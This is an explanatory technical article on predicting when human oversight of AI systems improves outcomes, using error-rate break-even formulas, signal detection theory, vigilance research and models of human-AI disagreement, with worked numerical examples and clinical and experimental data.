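# Modelling human-AI teams to predict when human oversight works

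## What an oversight model has to predict

A human-AI team consists of at least one person and at least one AI system that contribute to the same decision or piece of work. For example, a radiologist may read head scans alongside a program that marks suspected bleeding, or a clerk may approve payments that a program proposes. The person's job is often human oversight, which means watching what the AI system does and stepping in when something is wrong. A model of human oversight is meant to predict, before anyone deploys the system, whether that person's presence will improve the results.

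An oversight model has to predict whether reviewers will miss errors, whether they will change outputs that were right, and whether they will have a real chance to intervene. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) describes a profiling algorithm that Polish job centres used between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they were overworked and poorly trained, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

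Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while the systems are in use. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), this duty starts in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for the rest. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight: power to change the outcome, knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Neither Article 14 nor these conditions provide a way to predict whether a given arrangement will meet the requirement.

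### Oversight arrangements

An oversight arrangement is a rule for who sees which AI outputs, when, with what information, and with what power to change them. Four are common:

- **Approval of every output.** Nothing takes effect until a person signs it off.
- **Monitoring with power to intervene.** The system acts by default while a person watches and can stop or change what it does.
- **Deferral of selected cases.** The system acts alone on most cases and sends the others to a person, who decides them.
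- **Later audit of a sample.** A person checks some of the outputs after they have taken effect.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the most fundamental difference among oversight arrangements is causal. In some, the process cannot produce a decision without the human's contribution. They call this human "constitutive" and compare the role to a gate. In others, the process can finish without the human, who can only correct it, like a switch beside a track. A compulsory sign-off is constitutive even if it has become routine, and a thirty-second veto window is corrective, although the two may feel much alike to the person at the screen.

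The label for the human's role depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for routing, but has no real-time role in braking. Deferral is also mixed, since the human is indispensable for the cases the AI hands over but has no part in the rest.

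The difference between a gate and a switch matters for prediction because, when the reviewer is away or distracted, a gate holds everything up and a switch lets everything through, including errors.

Timing also matters, because someone who audits last week's outputs can change the system's future behaviour but not last week's decisions. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who read the logs of an AI learning assistant that 159 statistics students were using. The tutors had at least five conversations a week to comment on. Over three months, the project used their comments to update the assistant once, so the tutors could help students only through that update.

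### The basic account

Three rates are enough for a first prediction. The AI error rate, p, is the share of cases in which the AI's output is wrong before review. The catch rate, q, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer detects and corrects. The false override rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones.

After review, two groups of errors remain: the AI's errors that the reviewer let pass, and the new ones that the reviewer introduced.

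team error = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)f

Without review the error rate would be p. Review therefore reduces errors only if the errors it removes, pq, outnumber those it adds, (1 − p)f. Rearranged, the condition is

q/f > (1 − p)/p

If an AI errs on 5% of 1,000 outputs, it produces 50 wrong outputs and 950 correct ones. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and spoils 2% of correct outputs would fix 30 of the wrong ones and spoil 19 of the correct ones. That leaves 39 errors, 20 missed and 19 introduced by the reviewer, so review cuts the error rate from 5% to 3.9%.

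Now suppose the AI improves to an error rate of 1% and the reviewer works exactly as before. In a thousand outputs, the reviewer fixes 6 of the 10 errors but spoils 2% of the 990 correct outputs, or about 20. That leaves roughly 24 errors, so review has raised the error rate from 1% to about 2.4%. For this reviewer, the break-even point, f/(q + f), is an AI error rate of 3.2%.

As AI improves, a reviewer needs a much higher ratio of catch rate to false override rate to break even. The ratio must be 19 at p = 5%, 99 at p = 1%, and 999 at p = 0.1%. Since q cannot exceed 1, a reviewer who spoils more than about 1% of correct outputs at p = 1% adds errors on balance, even with perfect detection. The arithmetic does not depend on the reviewer being human, and *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same identity for chains of language-model calls in which one call revises the output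 of another.

A rubber stamp, someone who approves everything, has q = 0 and f = 0, so the team error is exactly p. Baum and Laux use a different argument to reach the similar conclusion that a person who clicks "approve" without judgement is not an overseer.

The oversight arrangement determines which cases the formula applies to. Under universal approval, it applies to every case. If a person checks a random tenth of outputs before release, the gain or loss is a tenth as large, so the reviewer in the example would lower a 5% error rate only to 4.89%. Under deferral, the person answers from scratch, so their own error rate on the deferred cases replaces the formula.

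Clinical data illustrate the condition. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reanalysed seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer, then gave a final decision. All three rates can be calculated from the counts it reports, as shown here for two of the studies.

| | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
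| AI error rate, p | 19.8% | 27.1% |
| Catch rate, q | 66.3% | 41.8% |
| False override rate, f | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| q/f achieved | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| q/f needed, (1 − p)/p | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Team error | 22.7% | 19.8% |

The radiologists reading knee scans caught far more of the AI's errors than the endoscopists did, but they made the AI's results worse, while the endoscopists improved them. The difference in outcome comes from f. A test that counts how many planted errors reviewers find would have wrongly ranked the radiologists higher.

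Both columns come from clinicians who committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, so f here includes every case in which someone stuck to a mistaken first opinion. A reviewer who sees only the AI's output may behave differently.

### Unequal costs, and the cost of looking

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. Let M be the loss from an AI error that reaches the world, V the loss from a false override, and k the cost of one review. Review is then worth having if

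pqM > (1 − p)fV + k

The reviewer who made the 1% AI worse removes 0.006 errors per case and adds 0.0198. If reviewing were free, it would still be worthwhile whenever a missed error costs more than 3.3 times as much as a false override. Suppose a missed error costs 1,000, a false override 100 and a review 2. Reviewing then saves 6 per case in missed errors and costs about 4 in false overrides and the review itself, so it is worthwhile even though it more than doubles the number of errors. If a review costs 5 instead, it is no longer worthwhile.

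Simpler rules in the literature are special cases of this one. With a perfect reviewer, the condition becomes p > k/M. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tests an AI reviewer using that version. A full check counts as 27 minutes and an escaped error as 600, so checking saves time on average when the error rate is above 4.5%. In almost every review, the AI checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two near that error rate.

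*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) represents an imperfect reviewer by a single number, the residual error rate after review. In its model, review is worthwhile if p exceeds the residual rate plus k/M. The residual rate is the team error from the basic account, and it changes with p. The reviewer in the example leaves a residual rate of 3.9% with one AI and 2.4% with the other. A residual rate measured on an error-prone system will therefore not carry over to a more accurate successor.

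A single M can also be too coarse. When an AI answers yes or no, false alarms (wrong yeses) and misses (wrong nos) rarely do equal harm. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) uses the AI's answer to determine which error's harm to count, in effect doing the calculation separately for yes and no answers.

### What the rates take for granted

The basic account assumes that reviewers correct every error they catch. People who estimate q from a detection test make the same assumption, sometimes without noticing. If the reviewer flags 60% of errors but corrects only half of those, q is 0.3. At p = 5%, the team error is then 5.4%, which is worse than with no review.

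The gap between detection and repair can be large. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a study of language models checking their own answers, found that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, detected 81.5% of its errors and corrected 26.8%.

The same gap exists when the original answer is correct, and there it protects the team. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own work rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct, 18 in all. In 15 of those cases the revision returned the same correct answer, so only the other 3 count towards f. Both results concern machines, and the gaps may be quite different in size for people, but anyone who measures a human reviewer also has to separate rejecting an answer from changing the outcome.

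The account also treats q and f as fixed, but they depend on how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how much evidence of error the reviewer wants before acting. Both factors can change with the arrangement.

### Better than whom?

So far the comparison has been with the AI working alone, but much of the research on human-AI teams uses a different one. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, distinguish two standards. Augmentation means the human with AI does better than the human alone. Complementarity, which they call synergy, means the human with AI does better than either alone.

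The choice of baseline can determine whether the team looks better or worse. Suppose the reviewer from the example would get 10% of cases wrong without AI. Paired with the AI, which has a 1% error rate, the reviewer gets 2.4% wrong. That is about three quarters fewer errors than the reviewer makes alone, but more than twice as many as the AI makes alone.

Real experiments show the same reversal. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a set of experiments that used one design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%, so the team achieved augmentation but not complementarity. In classifying bird images, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%, so the team achieved both. The knee MRI study shows the same pattern as the hotel reviews with smaller differences, at 76% for the radiologists, 80% for the AI and 77% together. The pooled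 averages in Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, also change sign depending on the baseline.

Augmentation is easy to achieve when the AI performs better than the person. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that the person need only accept whatever the AI proposes, which raises the question of why the person is there. For this reason, the experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), with more than 1,500 participants, used AI systems about as accurate as the people they were paired with.

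The right baseline depends on the available alternative. If the law or professional rules forbid full automation, augmentation is the useful measure. If an organisation is deciding whether to add a reviewer to a system that already runs, it should compare the team with the AI alone. Complementarity is the stricter test, but it usually measures accuracy. Under the cost condition, a team that fails this test can still prevent enough harm to justify the reviewer's salary.

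### Three kinds of model

Analytic models start from assumptions and derive their consequences. The break-even condition is one example, and Campagner and colleagues derive an equivalent condition. They assume that the AI is more accurate than the human and that the final decision is their shared answer whenever they agree. The team then beats both if and only if more than half of the human's overrides are right. This is equivalent to the break-even condition because pq counts the right overrides and (1 − p)f counts the wrong ones. Analytic models can show without data which quantities matter and where the verdict changes, but they cannot supply the values of those quantities.

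Statistical models get the values from records of people at work. Some just estimate q and f. Others, such as the Bayesian models that Campagner and colleagues discuss, describe how human and AI judgements arise and combine, and are fitted to data. Campagner and colleagues object that these models often rest on strong assumptions, such as normally distributed quantities, and that the conditions for a good team emerge only as a by-product of the fit.

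Estimating q and f requires the outcome of each case both before and after review. Overall accuracy before and after review shows only the net change. Reitich cites a published test in which GPT-4's score on 200 arithmetic problems fell from 191 to 183 after the model revised its own answers. Given only those totals, the model could have corrected none of its nine errors or all of them.

Fitted rates also depend on the setting they were estimated in. In Reitich's experiments, estimates from one sample predicted accuracy well on new problems of the same kind, but pooled estimates could fail when the mix of easy and hard problems changed. Upgrading an AI can change the mix of errors its reviewer sees in the same way. If a reviewer catches 90% of an AI's simple errors and 30% of its subtle ones, and the AI makes equal numbers of each, q is 0.6. An upgrade that removes the simple errors lowers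 q to 0.3, even though the reviewer has not changed.

Simulations compute outcomes for many artificial cases, which makes them useful when an arrangement has too many interacting parts for a formula. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a check on payments in the American food-assistance programme, where an AI flags suspected errors and people correct them. By default, each step succeeds 80% of the time, and the study counts how many jurisdictions reach a target error rate. When people reviewed only what the AI flagged, lowering the success rate of either step to 60% left 17 jurisdictions on target. Multiplying the two rates would predict this tie, since the product is 48% in both cases. When people also carried out ordinary review of unflagged cases, 25 jurisdictions reached the target with weaker detection and 24 with weaker correction, because ordinary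 review can find some of the errors the AI misses. A simulation can reveal this kind of interaction, but it cannot establish that real reviewers correct 80% of the errors they are shown. If they correct far fewer, the counts will change.

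## The reviewer as a detector of errors

A reviewer who becomes more suspicious usually catches more wrong outputs and also changes more correct ones, so the catch rate q and the false override rate f tend to rise and fall together. Signal detection theory, a theory of how people and machines pick out signals from noise, separates this suspicion from the reviewer's ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones.

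The theory reduces everything the reviewer notices about an output, such as an odd figure or a missing source, to one number, x, the evidence of error. Wrong outputs have a higher x on average, but the two distributions overlap because some correct outputs look odd and some wrong ones look fine. In the standard version, both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for correct outputs and d' for wrong ones, where d' is the reviewer's sensitivity. A reviewer with a d' of 0 can only guess, while at a d' of 3 the distributions overlap very little.

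The reviewer intervenes whenever x exceeds a criterion, c. Flagging a wrong output is a hit and flagging a correct one is a false alarm. If the reviewer repairs every wrong output they flag and spoils every correct one, the hit rate equals q and the false-alarm rate equals f:

q = Φ(d' − c)

f = Φ(−c)

Here Φ(a) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a. Lowering c raises both rates. Only a larger d' can raise q without raising f.

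Sensitivity and criterion can also be calculated from q and f. If z is the inverse of Φ, then d' = z(q) − z(f) and c = −z(f). In the clinical data described earlier, d' is 1.26 for the knee radiologists and 1.39 for the endoscopists. Their sensitivity was therefore similar, but their criteria were far apart, at 0.84 and 1.60. With the same sensitivity and a criterion of 1.74, the radiologists would have had a team error of about 17%, lower than the AI's own error rate. These figures are rough, since they pool many clinicians who had each committed to an answer beforehand, but they suggest that the radiologists' main problem was that they overrode the AI too readily.

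### Where to set the criterion

Let M again be the loss from a missed error and V the loss from a false override. Leaving aside the cost of looking, the expected loss per case is

pM(1 − q) + (1 − p)Vf

Raising c a little gives up some catches and avoids some false overrides. At the best criterion the two effects cancel, which happens when

pM × φ(c − d') = (1 − p)V × φ(c)

where φ is the height of the normal curve. The ratio φ(c − d')/φ(c) measures how many times likelier that evidence is to come from a wrong output than from a correct one. The reviewer should therefore intervene when this likelihood ratio exceeds

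β = (1 − p)V / (pM)

For two normal curves of equal width, the criterion that corresponds to this ratio is

c = d'/2 + ln(β)/d'

Suppose a reviewer has a d' of 1.5 and the AI errs on 5% of outputs. If missing an error and spoiling a correct output are equally bad, β is 19 and the best criterion is 2.71. The reviewer then catches about 11% of errors and spoils 0.3% of correct outputs. In a thousand outputs, the reviewer fixes between five and six of the 50 errors and adds about three, so the error rate falls only from 5% to about 4.75%.

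If a missed error is ten times as harmful as a false override, β falls to 1.9 and the best criterion to 1.18. The reviewer now catches 63% of errors and wrongly flags 12% of correct outputs. The overall error rate more than doubles, to about 13%, but the expected loss drops by 40% because most of the errors are now false overrides, which do less harm.

| d' | AI error rate | Cost of a miss relative to a false override | Best criterion | Catch rate | False override rate | Team error |
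|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 1 | 2.71 | 11% | 0.3% | 4.75% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 10 | 1.18 | 63% | 12% | 13.2% |
| 1.5 | 1% | 10 | 2.28 | 22% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| 3.0 | 5% | 1 | 2.48 | 70% | 0.7% | 2.1% |

A low catch rate can therefore be the best that a conscientious reviewer can do. The reviewer in the first row misses 89 of 100 errors, but their catch rate is 34 times their false override rate, whereas the two rates would be equal for a reviewer who changed outputs at random. An auditor who saw only the catch rate might suspect rubber-stamping, so they need both rates to judge diligence. Even a diligent reviewer may not be worth employing, since this one reduces errors by only about 2.5 per thousand outputs and each review costs something.

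A different criterion would also have let the reviewer from the basic account improve on the AI with a 1% error rate instead of making it worse. That reviewer's catch and false override rates imply a d' of 2.3 and a criterion of 2.05. Raising the criterion to 3.15 for the better AI would have reduced the catch rate to 20% and the team error to 0.88%. In this model, reviewers make things worse only when their criterion is wrong for the AI they are reviewing, because they could always set it so high that they never intervene.

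### From alarms to AI outputs

Research on alarms first applied the theory to human oversight. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed flight decks, power plants and automated factories in which an automated monitor watches a process and alerts a human operator. The monitor and the operator are both detectors, each with its own sensitivity and criterion, and the monitor's criterion determines how rare real faults are among the cases that reach the operator.

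Suppose 1% of readings are faults and the alarm has a d' of 3. The operator has a d' of 1.5, uses evidence independent of the alarm's, and treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. With a lenient setting, the alarm sounds for 93% of faults and 7% of normal readings, so only 12% of alerts are real. The operator should then confirm 29% of the real alerts, and the pair catches 27% of all faults. With a stricter setting, the alarm sounds for 69% of faults, but 53% of alerts are real. The operator should now confirm 80% of the real alerts, and the pair catches 55% of all faults, with fewer errors overall. The stricter setting is better for the team even though the alarm itself misses more faults, so engineers who tune an alarm, or an AI, on its own performance can easily choose the wrong setting.

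*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI. It argues that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, meaning inaccurate or unfair outputs. Features of the task, the system and the person can each affect the reviewer's sensitivity to errors or tendency to report them.

Someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count the unfair decisions a reviewer catches, and the catch rate depends on that choice. Suppose a reviewer flags 20 of 200 loan refusals. If a refusal is unfair only when the applicant's ethnicity changed the result, there may be 10 unfair refusals, 8 of them flagged, for a catch rate of 80%. A broader standard might also count refusals based on a postcode that stands in for ethnicity. If there are then 40 unfair refusals, 16 of them flagged, the same 20 flags give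 a catch rate of 40%.

Some kinds of unfairness do not show in a single case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fairness between groups, which overseers have to monitor across many decisions over days or weeks. A reviewer who sees one file at a time has close to zero sensitivity to that kind of error, and no choice of decision criterion will make up for that.

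The approach also works when the reviewer is a machine. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models judge restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. They varied the detail in the recommender's account of its own checks, but always showed the models the evidence that exposed each planted error. The models rejected at least 99% of wrong recommendations at every level of detail. As the accounts grew longer, however, the share of correct recommendations rejected rose from 58% to 96% in the most susceptible model, while it barely changed in two frontier models.

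### How much does the person contribute?

If the best reviewer of a very accurate system rarely intervenes, one may wonder how much the person is contributing. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure. Let Y be the machine's classification and X the action the person then chooses. The person's share of responsibility is

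Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X)

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, expressed in bits. H(X) is how uncertain an outside observer is about what the person will do, and H(X|Y) is how uncertain the observer remains after seeing the machine's classification. The share is 0 if the person always follows the machine and 1 if the person's choices are statistically independent of the machine's.

Douer and Meyer derive predictions by treating the person and the machine as two signal detectors with uncorrelated evidence about the same case. A rational person uses a lower criterion for cases the machine has marked as a signal and a higher one for the others. The share then decreases with the machine's d' and increases with the person's. In their numerical example, an operator authorises or aborts a weapon's attacks. The share is below 20% when the machine's d' is more than double the operator's,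 and close to zero when it is more than triple. When the two are equally good, the share is 40–60% if both are accurate and 60–80% if both are poor, because a poor machine adds little to the operator's own judgement.

The model gives the same share whether the attack needs the operator's approval (Baum and Laux's gate) or goes ahead unless the operator stops it (their switch), because it ignores time and assumes the operator is always paying attention.

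The model's other main prediction is that the person's share is larger when the machine's criterion differs greatly from the person's. When a machine has three times the person's sensitivity and a similar criterion, the person's share is under 10%. If the criteria differ by more than a factor of ten, the share rises to 40–50%. For example, if a machine raises the alarm at almost anything, the person still has to judge which alarms are real, however sensitive the machine is.

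*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested these predictions with 60 students in Tel Aviv. The students played factory inspectors who accepted or rejected items according to the height of a rectangle on the screen. Defective items were taller on average, but the heights overlapped, and 40% of items were defective. A red or green light showed a machine's verdict. Students gained a point for each correct decision and lost one for rejecting a good item or two for accepting a defective one. The students' d' was 1 or 2.3, depending on how far the heights overlapped. Each student judged 100 items with a machine whose d' was 1 and 100 with a machine whose d' was 2.3.

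| Student's d' | Machine's d' | Predicted share | Measured share | Best possible joint d' | Measured joint d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The predictions were good except for weak students with a strong machine, who contributed almost four times as much as they should have. In that condition, the light is wrong for about one item in eight. Under the model, the ideal student corrects about 7% of those mistakes and otherwise follows the light. The real students overrode it far more often and reached a joint d' of 2.0. They could have reached 2.3 by ignoring the rectangle and always following the light. Douer and Meyer attribute this to students overrating their own ability relative to the machine's.

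The share of responsibility measures how much the person changes the outcome, for better or worse. A large share therefore does not show that oversight is good, since someone who decided whether to override the machine by tossing a coin would score highly. The measure is most useful as a warning when the predicted share is close to zero, because the person can then usefully exercise less control than their formal role suggests.

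The second experiment gave 30 weak students two strong machines. One used the students' own ideal criterion. The other showed red for nearly every defective item and 65% of good ones, which raised the predicted share from 12% to 73%. Across both experiments, predicted and measured shares correlated strongly, and the only systematic bias was that weak students relied too little on a superior machine.

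Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, found that the ideal share is exactly zero in the control room of an Israeli cheese factory. An alert signals that a milk tank is empty, and the operator starts a wash that would ruin any milk still inside. About one alert in 4,000 is false. Climbing up to check a tank needlessly costs 750 shekels, and washing a full one costs 5,040. By the formula for β, the operator should check only if their own evidence raises the odds of a false alert by a factor of about 600. Operators judge from memory whether a tank is full and are right about 90% of the time, which raises the odds only by a factor of 9, so they should start the wash even when they suspect that the alert is false.

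The researchers then described to five employees a case in which an operator had done that and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among the five thought the action was mostly correct. The shift supervisor held the operator in the case fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar answers. The survey is very small, but it shows how employees can blame a colleague for following the best available rule.

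### Rare errors and long watches

The best criterion rises as errors become rarer, so a reviewer's catch rate in a test can be a poor guide to the catch rate at work. If half the outputs in a test are wrong, a reviewer with a d' of 1.5 and equal costs should use a criterion of 0.75, which catches 77% of errors. If the same reviewer then checks an AI that errs 5% of the time, and fully adjusts the criterion, the catch rate drops to 11% even though d' is unchanged. Anyone who estimates q from a test rich in errors should convert it to d' and then work out the catch rate for the real error rate.

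People who monitor for rare events also tend to detect fewer of them as a shift goes on, sometimes within five minutes, an effect known as the vigilance decrement. They may lose sensitivity, or they may keep it but demand more evidence before reporting an event as they learn how rare events are. Better displays or shorter shifts might help with lost sensitivity. If monitors are demanding more evidence, that calls for feedback or a reminder of the consequences of a miss.

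Researchers long attributed the decrement to both causes, with losses of sensitivity appearing mainly in fast and demanding tasks. The popular explanation for those losses is that monitoring drains a limited mental resource, a theory that *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) criticises as vague and at best qualitative. Jason McCarley and co-workers have developed a more exact alternative, in which the monitor is sometimes simply not attending. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, write the probability of reporting a signal in a form equivalent to

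(1 − ℓ) × Φ((R − c)/τ) + ℓ × g

The lapse rate, ℓ, is the share of cases on which the monitor's attention lapses. On those cases, the monitor guesses, answering "yes" with probability g. On the rest, the monitor reads the displayed evidence, R, with random errors of size τ and compares it with the criterion, c.

Lapses matter because they can be mistaken for a loss of sensitivity. A monitor with a d' of 3 might detect 93% of signals and raise false alarms on 7% of other cases. If the monitor stops attending to a tenth of cases and lets them all pass, the rates fall to 84% and 6%. The usual formula then gives a d' of 2.55, although the monitor discriminates as well as before when attending. These two rates are not enough to separate the effects of sensitivity, criterion, lapses and guesses. Researchers therefore vary the strength of the evidence and plot how often people respond at each level.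 A change of criterion moves the curve sideways, a loss of sensitivity flattens it, and lapses and guesses change its floor and ceiling.

With this method, *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) found evidence of stricter criteria, more lapses and some loss of sensitivity in 99 young adults. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* later tested 356 people under conditions designed to provoke a loss of sensitivity, but found decisive evidence against one. Participants did adopt stricter criteria, lapse more often and guess "yes" less often. The paper also reanalysed data from an earlier study and traced an apparent loss of sensitivity to a badly specified model.

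The task closest to reviewing AI output is probably the one Gyles and colleagues used, because participants had to judge what symbols meant. They saw four three-digit readings every 1.5 seconds for 12 minutes and had to decide whether each set came from normal or malicious network activity. One set in five was malicious. Among the 180 people analysed, detection hardly changed between the first four minutes and the last four. Lapses rose from about 5% to 7% of cases, but people also became slightly better at reading the numbers, and their decision criterion did not change. However, 12 minutes is a short watch, and a 20% signal rate is higher than an overseer of a good AI system would face.

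However, *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* found that d' fell sharply between the first and last blocks of an 18-minute task when people got no feedback, with a standardised effect of 1.09. With periodic feedback the effect was 0.40, and the criterion also became less strict than in the group without feedback. The study calculated d' from hits and false alarms, so lapses may account for part of the fall.

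On balance, stricter criteria and lapses are better supported as explanations than a loss of sensitivity, though sensitivity may still fall in some tasks. A model of a long watch should therefore let the criterion (c) and the lapse rate vary with time before it lowers sensitivity (d'). Fatigue from the volume of work also needs a model of workload.

### When the assumptions fail

The standard model assumes normal curves of equal width for convenience, and its predictions can depend heavily on that assumption. Suppose half of an AI's errors are blatant, with a d' of 3, and half are invisible to the reviewer, with a d' of 0. The average d' is still 1.5. If 5% of the AI's outputs are wrong and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the best reviewer catches 31% of errors, while the standard model predicts 11%. If a miss is ten times as bad, the best reviewer catches 45%, while the standard model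 predicts 63%. Being more suspicious doesn't help the reviewer find the invisible errors, so past a certain point it only adds false alarms. Before relying on a single d', it is worth checking whether reviewers catch some kinds of error nearly always and others almost never.

Some checks don't involve graded evidence at all. Gyles and colleagues point out that when a task follows a simple rule, such as deciding whether a digit is even, mistakes are more likely to come from blunders or guesses than from noisy evidence. Checking that a cited court case exists is similar. The catch rate then depends mostly on whether the reviewer makes the check, and lowering the criterion has little meaning.

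The theory also assumes that every output is either right or wrong. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) question this division in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* and offer a version in which a case can be a signal to some degree. This version suits an AI summary that is accurate but misleading in emphasis. For long outputs, the analyst also has to choose whether to measure errors per statement or per document, and the two rates can be very different. A reviewer who spoils 0.3% of correct statements would put a mistake into about one in nine error-free documents of 40 statements each.

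Finally, the best criterion depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which people may not know or agree on. A tenfold increase in the harm from a miss lowers the best criterion by 2.3/d'. For the reviewer with a d' of 1.5, this raises the catch rate from 11% to 63%. At a d' of 3, it raises the rate only from 70% to 90%, so an organisation that cannot estimate the harm from its errors has an extra reason to improve sensitivity.

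Running the calculation in reverse shows how much worse a miss would have to be than a false override to justify a reviewer's behaviour. The reviewer from the basic account acts as if a miss were 2.4 times as bad as a false override when the AI errs 5% of the time. At an error rate of 1%, the same behaviour makes sense only if a miss is about 12 times as bad. Managers can compare that figure with their own view of the stakes. The two may differ because reviewers face consequences of their own. The dairy operator has to leave the control room and climb a ladder to check a tank, and risks a reputation for incompetence if the milk is ruined.

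## When the human and the AI make the same mistakes

The detection models so far have mostly treated the reviewer's evidence as independent of the AI's. This assumption matters a great deal because a reviewer helps only when the AI is wrong, and their separate accuracy rates do not show how often the reviewer is right in those cases.

Suppose a person working alone is right on 85% of yes-or-no cases and an AI is right on 90%. If their errors are independent, 100 cases divide up as follows on average:

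| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 76.5 | 8.5 | 85 |
| Human wrong | 13.5 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

A perfect arbiter would pick the right answer whenever either the human or the AI had it. It would fail only on the 1.5 cases where both are wrong, reaching 98.5% accuracy. If each made the same number of errors as before, but the human was wrong on all 10 cases the AI got wrong, the arbiter would reach 90%, no better than the AI alone. If the two were never wrong on the same case, it would reach 100%.

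Let h be the person's error rate when working alone. The share of cases on which both are wrong is

j = hp + cov

where cov is the covariance between their errors, and the arbiter's accuracy is 1 − j. In the example hp is 1.5%, and cov can lie anywhere between −1.5% and 8.5%. Expressed as a correlation, that range runs from −0.14 to 0.79. The top of the range is below 1 because the two error rates differ, so a correlation of 0.79 here already means that the person misses everything the AI misses.

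The same table implies that a reviewer who can correct the AI only by knowing the answer independently has a catch rate of at most 1 − j/p. This limit is 85% if the errors are independent and zero if they overlap completely. Real reviewers can exceed it because recognising a wrong answer is sometimes easier than finding the right one. They can also fall short of it if the AI's answer misleads them.

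Real arbiters are also imperfect. With independent errors, the person and the AI disagree on 22 cases in 100, and the AI is right in 13.5 of them. Always siding with the AI therefore settles 61% of disagreements correctly, and an arbiter has to do better than that to improve on simply accepting the AI's answer.

### Why confidence cannot settle disagreements

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that following whoever is more confident can't guarantee good results when a human and an AI disagree, even if everyone's confidence perfectly matches how often they are right. The same is true of almost every other rule for settling disagreements.

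In this setting, two or more agents each give a probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes". An agent is calibrated if, for example, the answer is "yes" in 70% of the cases where it gives a probability of 70%, and likewise for every other probability it gives. Working alone, an agent answers "yes" when its probability is above one half. A collaboration strategy is a fixed rule that turns the agents' probabilities into one answer. The strategy is reliable if, in every possible setting with calibrated agents, it is at least as accurate as the *least* accurate agent. It is non-collaborative if it always follows the same agent's answer, as long as no agent gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. (If that agent's probability is exactly one half, the strategy must always give the same answer.) The theorem is that "every reliable collaboration strategy is non-collaborative".

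A small example based on their proof shows how things go wrong. A person and an AI judge 76 cases, and each spends half the time in each role in the table.

| Cases | True answer | One party's probability | The other's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Yes | 70% | 20% |
| 6 | No | 70% | 0% |
| 56 | No | 20% | 0% |

Both parties are calibrated. Of the 20 cases given a probability of 70%, 14 are "yes", and of the 70 cases given a probability of 20%, 14 are "yes". Each party alone gets 10 of the 76 cases wrong, an error rate of 13%. Following the more confident party gives the wrong answer on all 14 cases in the first row, because 20% is further from 50% than 70% is. Averaging the two probabilities gives 45%, which is wrong on the same 14 cases, so the team's error rate is 18% with either method.

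The general proof uses the same construction against any strategy. If a strategy does not always follow a given agent, then for some combination of reported probabilities it gives one answer while that agent favours the other. Peng and colleagues construct a trap, a case on which the agents report those probabilities and the strategy's answer is wrong. They then give each agent a decoy, a case with the opposite true answer that only that agent cannot distinguish from the trap, and choose the decoys' frequencies so that every agent stays calibrated. Each agent errs on either the trap or its own decoy, whichever is rarer. No agent therefore does worse than the strategy, and the agent that disagreed with it does strictly better. Repeating the construction for every agent and mixing the results in equal parts produces a setting in which the strategy does worse than every agent.

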